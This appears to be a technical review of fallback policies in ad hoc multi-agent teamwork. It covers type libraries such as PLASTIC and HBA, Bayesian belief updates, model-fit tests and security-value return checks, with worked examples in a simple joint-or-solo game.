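# Switching to fallback policies that do not depend on a distrusted teammate

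## The problem: relying on a teammate who may not be helping

A fallback policy is how an agent acts once it stops relying on a teammate. In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a robot, a program or sometimes a person. On many tasks, agents achieve more by working together, but a joint plan depends on each agent doing its part. If a teammate breaks down or works against the team, the agent relying on it can end up with a worse result than if it had worked alone. A fallback policy limits this loss, but it also gives up whatever the teammate would have contributed, and does so unnecessarily if the doubt was unfounded.

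The problem is worst between strangers. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for research on such encounters, gives two examples. Robots from different manufacturers may have to share a warehouse, and an assistant program may have to help people it has never met. Agents that train together can settle their conventions in advance, but an agent that meets a stranger has only its knowledge of the task and what it sees the stranger do.

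### What ad hoc teamwork takes for granted

Ad hoc teamwork studies cooperation with teammates with whom one has not trained or agreed on conventions. Peter Stone and colleagues posed it as a formal challenge in 2010. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) characterises it by three assumptions and illustrates them with drop-in soccer, where some or all of a team's players are strangers.

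The agent has not coordinated with its team beforehand. Nobody has assigned roles or held a joint practice, though the agent may have guesses, such as that a fast stranger will make a good striker. It cannot control its teammates, and can influence them only in ways their own style of play allows. The agent and its teammates share an objective. A forward whose contract pays a bonus for goals may look selfish at times, but Mirsky and colleagues still count the forward as a cooperator because the bonus does not conflict with winning the match.

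Assuming a shared objective is a problem for an agent that doubts a teammate. If everyone is trying to help, the agent only has to work out how to fit in, not whether to. Recent papers still make this assumption. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) states that the agents' goals are "never in conflict", and *JaxAHT* (September 2026) uses a fully cooperative setting with teammates that are "competent yet unknown".

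In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) objected to the assumption of full cooperation, which they blamed for the lack of work on adversaries in ad hoc teamwork. They could name one earlier example, a 2021 paper by Shafipour and Fallah. Their paper is a short position piece with no experiments, so its value lies in the difficulties it lists. An adversary might secretly control the policy of one team member, and it is unclear how to train agents to collaborate while allowing for that. Evaluation is also harder, since an agent may have to act differently towards an adversary than towards a partner who is merely bad at the task. They also wanted researchers to specify what the usual set-up leaves unstated, such as how often hostile agents join the group and how much they differ from one another.

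The standard definitions have not changed, although the count of earlier work is four years old and the related field of adversarial reinforcement learning does study attacks on learning agents.

### A small game

A simple repeated game shows the problem. In each round, an agent chooses between two tasks before it knows whether its teammate will turn up. The joint task gives a reward of 10 if the teammate turns up and 0 if it does not. The solo task gives 4 either way.

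A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. "Always pick the joint task" is a policy, and so is "pick the joint task until the teammate has missed two rounds, then work alone".

A teammate type is a hypothesis about how a teammate behaves. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe a type as a complete model that takes the history of the interaction so far and gives a probability for each action the teammate might take next. An expert can write types by hand, or an agent can carry them over from teammates it met earlier. The game has two types, a reliable teammate who turns up 90% of the time and a hostile one who turns up 20% of the time.

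These numbers describe the teammate's behaviour, not its motive. A clumsy teammate who turned up in one round out of five would look the same as the hostile one, and the agent should treat it the same way. Fujimoto and colleagues' distinction between an adversary and a weak partner starts to matter when the hostile teammate can choose which rounds to miss.

The best response to a teammate is the policy that earns the most given that teammate's behaviour. With the reliable type, it is to do the joint task every round, which earns 9 on average. With the hostile type, the joint task earns only 2, so the best response is to work alone for 4. In this game the best responses follow directly from the payoffs, but in larger problems they usually can't be computed exactly. A common substitute is to train a new agent against each teammate, but the experiments in *JaxAHT* suggest that this often underestimates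 how much a good partner could earn.

The security value is the most an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, also call it the maximin payoff. To find it, the agent considers the worst the other player could do to it under each of its own policies, then takes the policy whose worst case is best. Here the security value is 4, because the solo task yields that for certain, while any policy that sometimes picks the joint task could be left with a teammate who never comes. The calculation uses no teammate types or probabilities, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is wrong about who its teammate is.

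In this game, "work alone" is the best response to the hostile type, secures the guaranteed 4, and is a stand-alone mode, meaning a fallback that uses nothing the teammate does or says. In other games, one policy may not have all three properties. In rock-paper-scissors, which Powers and Shoham use as a motivating example, choosing at random with equal odds guarantees an even result on average. Paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock, but committing to paper gives up that guarantee. An agent designer who writes "fall back to something safe" therefore has to say which property they mean.

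### When the solo task becomes the better bet

The agent does not know which type it has been paired with. It keeps a belief, its current probabilities over the types, and with two types a single number is enough: b, the probability that the teammate is reliable. The joint task is then worth

9b + 2(1 − b) = 2 + 7b

which exceeds 4 when b is above 2/7, or about 0.29. Put another way, the joint task is the better choice when the teammate's overall chance of turning up is above 40%.

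The threshold may look low, since an agent that thinks its teammate is probably hostile, with b at 0.4, should still pick the joint task. It should do so because the occasional 10 makes up for the rounds that pay nothing. The threshold depends on the payoffs rather than on distrust itself. If the solo task paid 7, the threshold would rise to 5/7, and the agent would need to be fairly confident in its teammate before choosing the joint task.

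The agent updates its belief about the teammate's type after each round it observes. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives the general rule, which is Bayes' rule applied to types. The agent multiplies its prior belief in each type by the probability that this type would have produced the observed history, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its rounds.

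With two types the sums are easiest in odds, b divided by 1 − b. A reliable teammate misses a round 10% of the time and a hostile one 80%, so each absence divides the odds by 8. Each appearance multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, which is 4.5. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1:

| What the agent has seen | Odds on "reliable" | Belief | Joint task worth | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
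| Nothing yet | 9 | 0.90 | 8.3 | Joint |
| One absence | 1.125 | 0.53 | 5.7 | Joint |
| One absence, one appearance | 5.06 | 0.84 | 7.8 | Joint |
| Two absences | 0.14 | 0.12 | 2.9 | Solo |

So the agent ignores one absence and falls back after two in a row. The number of absences needed depends heavily on the agent's initial belief. An agent that starts at 0.5 falls back after one, while an agent that starts at 0.99 takes three. In their experiments, Albrecht and colleagues found that prior beliefs can have a significant effect on long-run payoffs. A good record has the same effect as a high prior. After the teammate has appeared three times, the agent that began at 0.9 needs four absences in a row before it falls back, and a hostile teammate who knows the rule can exploit this.

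Albrecht and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions of its teammate's behaviour eventually become correct if the teammate's type stays fixed, the true type is among those the agent considers, and the agent did not initially give that type a probability of zero. They also show the rule failing when the type changes. In their example, a teammate switches at random between a type that always plays A and a type that always plays B. Once it has played both, the history is impossible under either type, and the formula divides zero by zero. The joint-or-solo game avoids that breakdown because both types sometimes turn up and sometimes don't. It still has a milder problem. If a teammate behaves well for a long time and then turns hostile, the agent is slow to notice because the old rounds still count in full.

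The 2/7 threshold compares the two tasks for the current round only, as the agent in this game does. That comparison is right if the agent sees attendance whichever task it picks. If it sees attendance only by going to the joint task, a round spent there also gives it information it can use later. With two rounds left, this lowers the threshold from 0.29 to about 0.20. With five rounds left and a belief of 0.12, trying the joint task once more is worth slightly more than working alone throughout (20.4 points against 20). The planning method that Albrecht and colleagues study accounts for this by working out how each possible action would change later beliefs. An agent that ignores the value of this information will fall back somewhat too early and never return, because it gets no further evidence about its teammate.

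### Do trained agents get this right?

Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) study the closest published relative of the game in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*. They object that ad hoc teamwork research tends to treat collaboration as always the best option. In one of their two test environments, a pair of agents moves around a small grid. Each corner tile gives an agent a reward of 1 or 0, depending on that agent's goals, but only if both agents go there. A tile in the centre gives a reward of 0.2 to an agent that reaches it alone. Each agent sees a noisy cue about its teammate's goals and has to judge whether to go to a corner.

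When a trained agent and its teammate had no goal in common, the agent sometimes headed for a corner where the teammate would never join it, whichever learning method was used. An agent trained with PPO, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, picked the correct tile less than 30% of the time. When the goals did overlap, the agents cooperated less than the optimal policy would have. The method that Taylor-Davies and colleagues propose learns which goal to pursue separately from how to reach it. In a harder foraging task, agents trained with it pursued worthwhile goals over 90% of the time, but they passed up beneficial cooperation slightly more often than agents trained with the methods it beat overall.

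This is decent evidence that judging when to act without a teammate is a separate skill that general training does not reliably produce. The evidence is weaker for hostile teammates, because the teammates in these experiments had different goals but did not gain from the agent's failure. The cue about their goals was also noisy but honest, and a hostile teammate would have a strong incentive to fake it.

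### Four views of the switch

Researchers disagree about what should replace the simple rule above. Some propose that the agent match its policy to the teammate's type. The agent keeps a policy library, a stored set of policies usually with one for each type, and chooses among them based on its belief about the teammate. The agent in the game does this with a library of two policies.

Other work focuses more on guaranteeing a minimum reward than on identifying the teammate. Powers and Shoham's algorithm, an early example, returns to the maximin policy whenever its average reward falls too far below the security value, without needing to know why the reward fell.

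Withdrawal can also deter betrayal. A teammate that wants at least part of what the joint task produces has a reason not to betray an agent that stops cooperating after a betrayal, but a saboteur may want none of it. The remaining view removes the switch. Designers train one policy with both reliable and unreliable teammates, and whatever caution it needs becomes part of how it acts in every round.

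These views differ on two questions. The first is how much team performance a fallback gives up, especially when the teammate was reliable after all and the round is worth 4 instead of 9. The second is exploitability, meaning what a hostile teammate can gain once it knows what makes the agent switch, or knows that the agent never will.

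## First view: recognise the teammate's type and switch to a matching policy

This view is plausible because agents that face the same task tend to settle on a limited number of ways of doing it. An agent that has worked with many teammates has therefore probably met one similar to the next. It can prepare a library of policies in advance, when it has plenty of time, with a good response to each type of teammate. When it meets a new teammate, it only has to identify the type, which takes far fewer observations than learning to cooperate from scratch. Falling back needs no separate mechanism, because working alone is one more policy in the library. The agent switches to it when it believes the teammate is probably one that will not help.

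### How PLASTIC builds and uses a library

Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues presented the best-known version of this idea, an algorithm called PLASTIC, in *Making Friends on the Fly* (2016). One variant, PLASTIC-Policy, stores a policy for each past team. The other, PLASTIC-Model, stores predictions of how past teammates act and uses them to plan.

An agent using PLASTIC-Policy does most of the work before it meets the stranger. It plays a large number of practice games with each team, trying out different actions. After each action it records the situation, what it did, the reward and the situation that followed. A learning method called fitted Q iteration turns these records into a policy. The method gives each action in each situation a score, which starts at zero, and repeatedly resets it to

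Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the situation that followed, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After enough passes the scores estimate long-run reward, and the policy is to take the action with the highest score. All the records come from games with one team, so the scores already reflect that team's habits.

The records also serve as a rough model of each past team. To predict what a team would do now, the agent finds the most similar situation in its records of that team and looks up what happened next.

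With a new team, the agent repeats three steps throughout the game:

1. It takes the action recommended by its policy for the past team it currently finds most probable.
2. It compares what happened with what each past team's records predict, and turns the size of the mismatch into a probability P. A close match gives a high P.
3. It multiplies its weight on each past team by 1 − η(1 − P), where η is at most 0.5, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

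The multiplication in the last step replaces Bayes' rule, under which one wrong prediction can cut a model's probability to zero even if all its others were right, while a model that guesses almost at random keeps a nonzero probability. Barrett and colleagues expected that their stored models would never fit a stranger exactly, so they wanted an update that penalises mistakes less. With η at 0.1, as in their soccer experiments, a single observation can cut a weight by at most 10% before rescaling.

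Forgiveness lengthens the detection delay, the time an agent keeps relying on a hostile teammate before it falls back. In the joint-or-solo game, an agent that starts with a belief of 0.9 and uses Bayes' rule works alone after two absences in a row. With PLASTIC's update, it would take 43 absences with η at 0.1, and 7 with η at its maximum of 0.5. The delay matters little in soccer, where the agent updates after every action, but it would matter a great deal to an agent that learns about its teammate once a day.

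PLASTIC-Policy also follows the most probable type regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. In the game, this moves the switching point from a belief of 2/7 to a belief of 1/2, which makes the agent too quick to work alone. It can also make the agent too willing to cooperate. If a teammate has a 20% chance of being hostile, the agent cooperates fully, even if a hostile teammate could do enough damage to make cooperating a bad choice.

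PLASTIC-Model avoids this problem by planning against all the types at once. It first learns a decision tree for each past teammate, which predicts the teammate's next move from a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation. Before each action, the agent simulates many possible futures. For each one, it draws a teammate model at random, in proportion to its current belief, and keeps that model until the simulation ends. Barrett and colleagues found that drawing a new model at every step can lead to situations that none of the models would produce. The agent then takes the action that did best across the simulations, so an unlikely but dangerous type still affects the choice.

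PLASTIC-Model requires the agent to simulate the task quickly and accurately. Barrett and colleagues could do this on a small grid but not in simulated soccer, so they tested PLASTIC-Model on the grid and PLASTIC-Policy in soccer.

### The pursuit and soccer experiments

In the pursuit task, four predators try to surround a prey that moves at random on a grid whose edges wrap around. The agent controls one predator and a different program controls the other three. Barrett and colleagues counted how many times the team caught the prey in 500 steps. Their baseline was an agent that ran the same program as its teammates.

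| Grid | Teammates | What the agent knew about them | Captures, PLASTIC-Model | Captures, copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 5 | Greedy: head for the nearest free cell beside the prey | Their exact behaviour | 91.7 | 67.8 |
| 5 × 5 | Teammate-aware: leave the closest cell to whoever is farthest away | Their exact behaviour | 80.5 | 63.9 |
| 20 × 20 | Greedy, with occasional detours | Their exact behaviour | 15.1 | 6.1 |
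| 20 × 20 | Pick a new destination near the prey at every step | Their exact behaviour | 14.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 × 20 | 29 programs written by students | Four hand-written models, none of them correct | 13.4 | 10.0 |

The last row matters most for this view. The students had written their predators for a course assignment, without planning for strangers to join the team, and the agent could compare them only with the four hand-written behaviours. It still did better than it would have by running a copy of the students' own program, which surprised Barrett and colleagues. They then had the agent learn models from 28 of the student teams and tested it with the one left out. It beat copying again, though it did worse than an agent that had also observed the team it was playing with. It also did far better than copying when it played with 12 teams from a different year's class, none of which it had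 observed.

The soccer experiments used half field offence, a task in which the attackers have 50 seconds to score before the defence captures the ball or it leaves their half. The agent joined one of seven teams, six of them entrants in the 2013 RoboCup simulation league and the seventh a basic program on which many entrants build. It had observed 100,000 practice games with each. In the two-against-two version, the main comparisons came out as follows:

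- An agent that knew which team it had joined, and so always used the right policy, set the upper limit. PLASTIC-Policy reached that level within 25 games.
- A single policy trained on the data from all seven teams scored in 38.2% of games, and PLASTIC-Policy beat it from the start.
- An agent that tried out the seven policies and kept track of how often each one scored took about 1,750 games to match the single policy, and about 10,000 to reach 41.8%.

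PLASTIC-Policy was much faster because it learned from every movement its teammates made, while the trial-and-error agent got one noisy result per game. After five games, PLASTIC-Policy gave the right team the highest probability 90% of the time, though it needed more than 15 games to become 90% sure. The ordering was the same in the four-against-five version. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015), an earlier account of the same experiments, reports that the team without the agent scored in 19% of two-against-two games and 29% of four-against-five games. The agent therefore clearly helped, and it helped more when it had only one partner.

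Barrett and colleagues describe the seven soccer teams as previously unknown, but the library held a policy for every one of them. The soccer results therefore show that an agent can quickly pick the right policy from a complete library. Only the pursuit experiments tested teammates missing from the library, and all of those teammates were trying to catch the prey. Barrett and colleagues assume throughout that teammates share the agent's goal, and they remark that in soccer one can usually assume a teammate won't deliberately pass to the other side.

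### Weighing every type before acting

PLASTIC-Model is one of a family of methods that plan against a whole belief about the teammate's type. The general form is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) describe in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*. It is named after John Harsanyi, who introduced types into game theory, and Richard Bellman, whose equation relates the value of a decision to the value of the decisions after it.

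HBA gives each of the agent's possible actions a value:

E(a) = Σ over types [ belief in type × Σ over teammate's actions ( probability of that action under the type × value of the outcome ) ]

The value of an outcome is the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. The agent works out that later value with the same formula, using the belief it would hold by then, and takes the action with the highest value. In the joint-or-solo game, looking one round ahead gives the 2/7 threshold, and looking further ahead gives the lower thresholds that account for what the agent would learn. The computation needed for a full calculation grows exponentially with the number of players, actions and situations, so large problems need either a short horizon or random sampling of futures.

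Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA on level-based foraging, in which players on a grid collect food and some items need several players to lift. Three players had to collect eight items on a 10 × 10 grid. Some teammates followed simple rules, such as "go to the closest food you can see", and others learned as they went. A fifth of the time a teammate was "defective" and changed behaviour at random every 10 to 30 steps. HBA's stored types covered the simple rules but wrongly assumed that teammates could see the whole grid, so no stored type was exactly right. Even so, HBA earned more than twice as much per step as three algorithms that learned during the task, and more than three times as much with an update that favours recent evidence. It completed 83% of the tasks, compared with 73% to 75% for the other algorithms and 100% for human players.

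HBA has also been tested against human opponents. At a public science exhibition in 2012, 241 visitors played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against either HBA or a simpler learning algorithm. HBA had a handful of types describing how people might play, and it won significantly more often than the visitors or the other algorithm did. This is evidence that a library of types can work against an opponent, although the visitors had only a few minutes with the agent and little chance to learn how it predicted them.

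*Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman and colleagues, 2015) describes how an agent can recognise an unfamiliar task and choose a policy for it within a few attempts. The method was developed outside teamwork research, but it carries over if each teammate type counts as a task, because a new teammate changes what the agent's actions lead to. Before deployment, the agent learns how much reward each policy tends to earn on each task and what signals to expect. During deployment, it runs a policy for an episode, observes the signals, which may simply be rewards, and updates its belief over tasks with Bayes' rule. Rosman and colleagues also found that a larger policy library is more likely to contain a good match, but the agent needs more attempts to find it.

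The method often picks the next policy by looking for improvement. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022), which builds on the method, describes the standard version. The agent calculates the best average reward it could expect under its current belief, then chooses the policy most likely to exceed that figure. This encourages the agent to try things, but it's a poor way to decide when to fall back, because a safe fallback has no chance of doing better than expected. In the joint-or-solo game, working alone always gives 4, so the best average reward is at least 4 and working alone can never exceed it. The joint task sometimes gives 10 with either type of teammate. An agent using this rule would therefore choose the joint task in every round, even when almost certain that its teammate is hostile. Choosing the policy with the highest average reward, as HBA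 does, avoids this problem.

An agent that learns only from rewards stops learning about its teammate once it works alone. An agent that also watches the teammate's movements, as PLASTIC's does, can keep updating its belief about the teammate and notice if it made a mistake.

### When the teammate changes during the task

Most of these methods assume that a teammate keeps the same type throughout. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's defective players broke that assumption, so HBA added up the probabilities of the teammate's past actions instead of multiplying them as Bayes' rule does. The sum gave the most weight to recent actions and none to actions more than about ten steps old. In a smaller foraging test where a teammate changed type every 10 to 20 steps, HBA with the weighted sum did as well as a version that always knew the teammate's current type. It did significantly better than HBA with Bayes'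 rule, whether Bayes' rule used the whole history or only the last nine steps.

The weighted sum has a drawback that could not show up in those experiments, because the agent started with equal belief in every type. It does show up in the joint-or-solo game. The table shows how many times in a row the teammate must be absent under each rule before the agent works alone.

| Update rule | Starting belief 0.9, no history | Starting belief 0.5, teammate has just turned up 100 times running |
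| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule, whole history | 2 | 73 |
| Bayes' rule, last nine rounds | 2 | 5 |
| PLASTIC's update, η = 0.1 | 43 | 112 |
| Weighted sum | Never | 7 |

With a weighted sum, a long run of absences shifts the odds by a factor of 8, the same as a single absence does. That is too little to overcome a starting belief of 0.9, so the agent keeps waiting for a teammate who never comes. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the unweighted sum is certain to find the true mix of types if, in the long run, the types never choose the same action and each type acts predictably. Without such conditions, it can settle on the wrong mix. The guarantee does not cover reliable and hostile teammates who both turn up some of the time, because they meet neither condition. It also does not cover a saboteur who mostly behaves like a good teammate.

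Using Bayes' rule on a short window looks best in the table, but it lost to the weighted sum in foraging, probably because the foraging types followed fixed rules. If a type never makes a certain move, a single such move within the window reduces its probability to zero under Bayes' rule. In the joint-or-solo game, either type could make any move. A designer therefore has to look at the types in the library before choosing an update rule.

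Another approach is to look directly for the moment of change, as Ravula, Alkoby and Stone did in 2019 with ConvCPD, a method Mirsky and colleagues summarise. The agent calculates how well each known type fits the teammate's behaviour at each point in time and arranges the results like an image. A convolutional neural network, a kind often used to recognise pictures, then looks for the pattern that marks a change of type. Once it has found the change, the agent can discard the older evidence. In the second column of the table, an agent that recognised the first absence as a change and reset its belief to 0.5 would fall back at once.

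That speed has a drawback, since a reliable teammate also misses a round now and then. An agent that treated every absence as a change would often commit a false fallback, which is falling back when the teammate is reliable.

*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) addresses the timing problem for a robot that shares a workspace with another agent whose type may change once, at an unknown moment. At each step the robot estimates the other agent's current type, the probability that a switch has just happened, and the other agent's next action. A detection counts only if the switch probability crosses a threshold close enough to the true moment of change, because a late detection doesn't keep the robot safe in the meantime. In this work, safety depends on the worst detection performance across plausible conditions. That is a sensible standard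 for a fallback, because a good average can hide a situation in which the robot fails to notice the change. The method still assumes a known list of types and a single switch, and a hostile teammate has no reason to keep to either.

### When no stored type fits

In practice, the true type is often missing from the library, though sometimes this does little harm. Suppose the agent in the joint-or-solo game, with only its reliable and hostile types, meets a teammate who turns up 60% of the time. Over many rounds its belief will settle on "reliable", since 60% attendance fits that type slightly better than the hostile one. The agent then expects 9 points a round and gets 6, but the joint task is still the right choice. If the teammate turns up only half the time, the agent ends up treating it as hostile and works alone for 4 points, when the joint task would have averaged 5. The agent's label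 switches from hostile to reliable at about 58% attendance, but the joint task is better for any attendance above 40%, so the agent will wrongly work alone with any teammate between those two figures.

Albrecht and colleagues studied when an agent can still complete its task with incorrect types. They give a series of increasingly strong guarantees and the conditions for each. For optimal play, the condition is a probabilistic bisimulation between the stored types and the true ones. Roughly, this means that every situation in the real interaction has a matching situation in the imagined one, with the same payoffs and the same chances of moving on to matching situations. The types can be wrong about how a teammate makes its decisions, as long as the errors don't affect anything the agent's plan depends on. Albrecht and colleagues note that a designer can check this condition in practice, but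 the check needs some description of the true types, which the agent doesn't have for a stranger.

The pursuit results fit this pattern. The hand-written predators worked differently from the students' programs, but both headed for the prey and tried to surround it, so planning with the wrong model still put the agent in useful positions.

A saboteur breaks this pattern because it lacks the one trait that all the stored types share. Suppose a designer expects only honest teammates and gives the agent two types, a punctual one who turns up 90% of the time and a slow one who turns up 60% of the time. The joint task is worth 9 points a round on average with the punctual type and 6 with the slow type, so the agent never has a reason to work alone. Now it meets a saboteur who turns up in two of the first ten rounds. If the agent began with equal belief in both types, after those ten rounds it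 is more than 99.99% sure that the teammate is the slow type. It keeps choosing the joint task and earns 2 points a round, half of what it could guarantee by working alone.

The agent becomes so confident because its belief only compares the stored types with one another. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 hides how badly every type explains the evidence. Something similar happened to HBA in foraging, though without a hostile teammate. HBA often gave high probability to two of the simple rules when the teammate was a learning algorithm, because the learners had come to behave much like those rules.

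Research on type libraries still mostly uses friendly types. In *RecBayes* (2025), an agent has to identify its team, its task or both in large environments that it can see only in part. Its teams' possible strategies include a greedy one, which heads straight for the nearest target, and a teammate-aware one, which goes for the most valuable target and steers around the others. These closely resemble the greedy and teammate-aware predators of 2016. Methods for inferring a type have become much more capable since then, but researchers have not widened the range of types to include a teammate who wants the team to fail.

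### Adding a hostile type, or a verdict of "none of these"

One fix is to add a hostile type to the library. In the last example, the agent could start with a belief of 0.1 in a hostile type that turns up 20% of the time, and 0.45 in each of the other two types. After the same ten rounds, its belief in the hostile type is about 0.86 and the joint task is worth only about 2.6 points, so the agent works alone.

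This works because the designer guessed correctly how the saboteur would behave. If the agent watched only attendance, a saboteur who turned up to every round and damaged the product would match the punctual type perfectly. The designer can add more hostile types, but each one needs a description of what it does, so the agent can still only choose a good response to forms of sabotage that the designer thought of. A larger library also takes longer to search, and a vaguely described hostile type will match some honest teammates who are merely clumsy.

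The other repair is to test each type on its own, as well as comparing types with each other. Albrecht and colleagues propose an automated test that calculates a statistic from the teammate's past actions and compares it with the values expected if the type were correct. The algorithm works out those values during the interaction and can combine several statistics in one test. If the observed value is too extreme, the agent rejects the type. The test becomes exact as the interaction goes on, and in experiments it was accurate and needed little computation.

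In the example with two honest types, a slow teammate would have about a 1.2% chance of appearing two or fewer times in ten rounds, and a punctual teammate's chance would be far smaller. The test therefore rejects both types at the usual 5% level, even though the agent's belief still gives the slow type a probability of more than 99.99%. The test needs no description of sabotage because it only checks whether the teammate's behaviour fits any of the honest types.

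It is less clear what the agent should do when none of its stored models fits a teammate. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2022), in *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use a simple version of the test in a game where three guards defend a fort against three attackers. The agent tracks the fraction of a player's actions that each stored model predicted correctly. If that fraction falls below a threshold for every model, they suggest that it may be time to acquire a new one. This is realistic because their models are small decision trees that can learn from limited data. Learning a new model suits an unfamiliar teammate who is friendly. If the teammate is a saboteur, however, the agent would have to keep working with it while gathering data, and would be exposed to its sabotage in the meantime.

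A library agent could instead fall back as soon as every type fails the test, but strangers often fit no stored type and are still worth working with. None of the 29 student teams in the pursuit experiment matched the agent's four models, yet the agent did well by acting on the closest ones. It would have lost that benefit if it had stopped cooperating with every teammate it could not identify, unless the test was loose enough to accept the student teams. Repeated testing also makes the agent more likely to reject a good teammate. If it applies the 1.2% test to every block of ten rounds, it will reject an honest slow teammate at least once in about 22% of partnerships that last 200 rounds.

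A failed test shows that the teammate is unfamiliar, but not whether it is harmful. The agent can use its own rewards as a second signal, since it usually earns more with a friendly stranger than it would alone. A return check does this by triggering the fallback when average reward drops below the security value. Requiring both signals would keep the agent from falling back when an unfamiliar teammate is friendly, but it would also take longer to detect a harmful one.

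At least one algorithm, Chakraborty and Stone's CMLeS, already makes the whole switch. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, CMLeS learns to respond to other players whose behaviour depends only on a limited stretch of recent history. If a player does not fit that description, the algorithm stops trying to model it and plays its maximin strategy. This last policy in the library comes from the work on guaranteed minimums.

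## Second view: keep a policy that guarantees a minimum without the teammate

A policy library covers only the teammates that an agent has met or that its designer thought of, so it will never cover every teammate. More observation does not always help. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) point out in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* that a player may base each action on the whole history of the game. The agent sees each history only once, and the player's earlier actions may not predict its next one, so the agent can't learn how to respond.

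The agent can still protect itself by keeping a policy that earns the security value whatever anyone else does, and switching to it when cooperation earns less. In the joint-or-solo game, that policy is to work alone for 4 points a round. Researchers who take this view want the agent to try for more than 4, with a type library or any other method, and to be sure of about 4 if that fails.

### What the agent has to guarantee

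Powers and Shoham turned this idea into three requirements for an agent that repeatedly plays the same game with the same partner. The designer chooses a target class of partners, such as a type library, and an acceptably small shortfall ε.

| Requirement | Partner | Minimum average reward | In the joint-or-solo game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted optimality | Any member of the target class | V_BR − ε | 9 − ε with the reliable type |
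| Compatibility | A copy of the agent | V_selfPlay − ε | 10 − ε |
| Safety | Anyone | V_security − ε | 4 − ε |

V_BR is what the best response to that partner would earn. The security value is

V_security = max over π₁ of [ min over π₂ of EV(π₁, π₂) ]

where π₁ stands for the agent's policies, π₂ for the partner's, and EV for the agent's expected reward.

V_selfPlay is based on Nash equilibria, which are pairs of policies where neither player gains by changing only its own. Suppose two copies of the agent each choose between working alone, which pays 4, and a joint task, which pays 10 each but only if both choose it. In the three equilibria, both choose the joint task, both work alone, or each chooses the joint task 40% of the time. The first pays each copy 10, and the other two pay 4 on average. Powers and Shoham discard any equilibrium if another is better for some player and worse for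 none, then take the agent's lowest reward in those that remain. Only the first equilibrium remains here, so V_selfPlay is 10.

An agent that always works alone meets the safety requirement but not the other two. A library agent can meet targeted optimality but fail safety, as the agent in the earlier example did when it mistook a saboteur for a slow but honest teammate.

The agent only has to meet these requirements eventually. For any ε and any small probability δ, there must be a number of rounds after which each requirement holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Safety is therefore a guarantee about the long-run average, so the agent can still lose badly in a single round or stay below 4 for a while.

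### The return check

Powers and Shoham's algorithm combines three simple strategies, and it takes the target class to be stationary partners, meaning those who draw their action from the same distribution every round. It works as follows:

1. The agent opens with a bullying strategy called BullyMixed. This is the mix of actions that would pay the agent most if its partner gave in and played a best response to it.
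2. It then continues for a second trial period. If bullying earns clearly less than it should, the agent switches, with some probability each round, to a best response to what the partner has done so far.
3. It chooses a policy for the rest of the game. If the partner's actions had nearly the same frequencies at the start and end of the trial, the agent plays a best response to the whole history. If they did not but bullying has paid well, it keeps bullying. Otherwise it plays a best response to the most recent rounds, which it recalculates as it goes.
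4. Before each further block of rounds, it compares its average reward with the security value. If the average is below V_security − ε₀, where ε₀ is a small margin, it plays the maximin policy for that block. If not, it plays the policy it chose.

The last step, the return check, uses only the game's payoffs and what the agent has earned. Powers and Shoham state that the algorithm meets all three requirements after a number of rounds proportional to (b/ε)³ × 1/δ, where b is the largest difference between payoffs. Halving the acceptable shortfall, ε, therefore takes eight times as many rounds. They omitted the proof because of its length.

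In the joint-or-solo game, a margin of 0.5 sets the trigger at an average return of 3.5. After 20 rounds on the joint task, the check detects the hostile teammate about 91% of the time. With the reliable teammate, the chance of a false fallback is less than one in a billion. Bayes' rule with a starting belief of 0.9 triggers the fallback after only two absences in a row, so the return check is slower but causes far fewer false fallbacks.

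A good record delays the switch even longer. The average covers every round after an initial period, so a teammate who shows up 100 times in a row and then stops can miss 186 rounds before the average falls below 3.5. With Bayes' rule and an even starting belief, the switch takes 73 absences. The guarantee holds throughout because the good rounds offset the bad ones in the average.

The check also lets the agent try its chosen policy again if its average has risen above the trigger after a block of working alone. If that policy is the joint task and the teammate has gone for good, the average settles near 3.5, and the agent works alone in about seven rounds out of eight. The eighth round is mostly wasted, but it gives the agent a chance to notice if the teammate returns.

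### The tournament, and yielding to a bully

Powers and Shoham tested the algorithm on GAMUT, which generates many kinds of games from game theory, in a tournament with six learning algorithms and four fixed strategies. Every entrant played every other and a copy of itself. Each pairing lasted 200,000 rounds, and Powers and Shoham compared average rewards over the last 20,000. Their algorithm earned the most against every opponent except itself. When playing copies of itself, it came a close second to an algorithm called Hyper-Q.

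BullyMixed did better in one respect, because the algorithm always gave way to it. For example, in the game of Chicken, each player chooses to dare or to yield. If one dares and the other yields, the darer gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both yield, each gets 2, and if both dare, each gets nothing. BullyMixed always dares, so the agent's best response is to yield and get 1. This is also its security value, since yielding guarantees at least 1 and daring guarantees nothing. Because the agent earns exactly its security value, the return check never triggers, and BullyMixed gets 4 every round.

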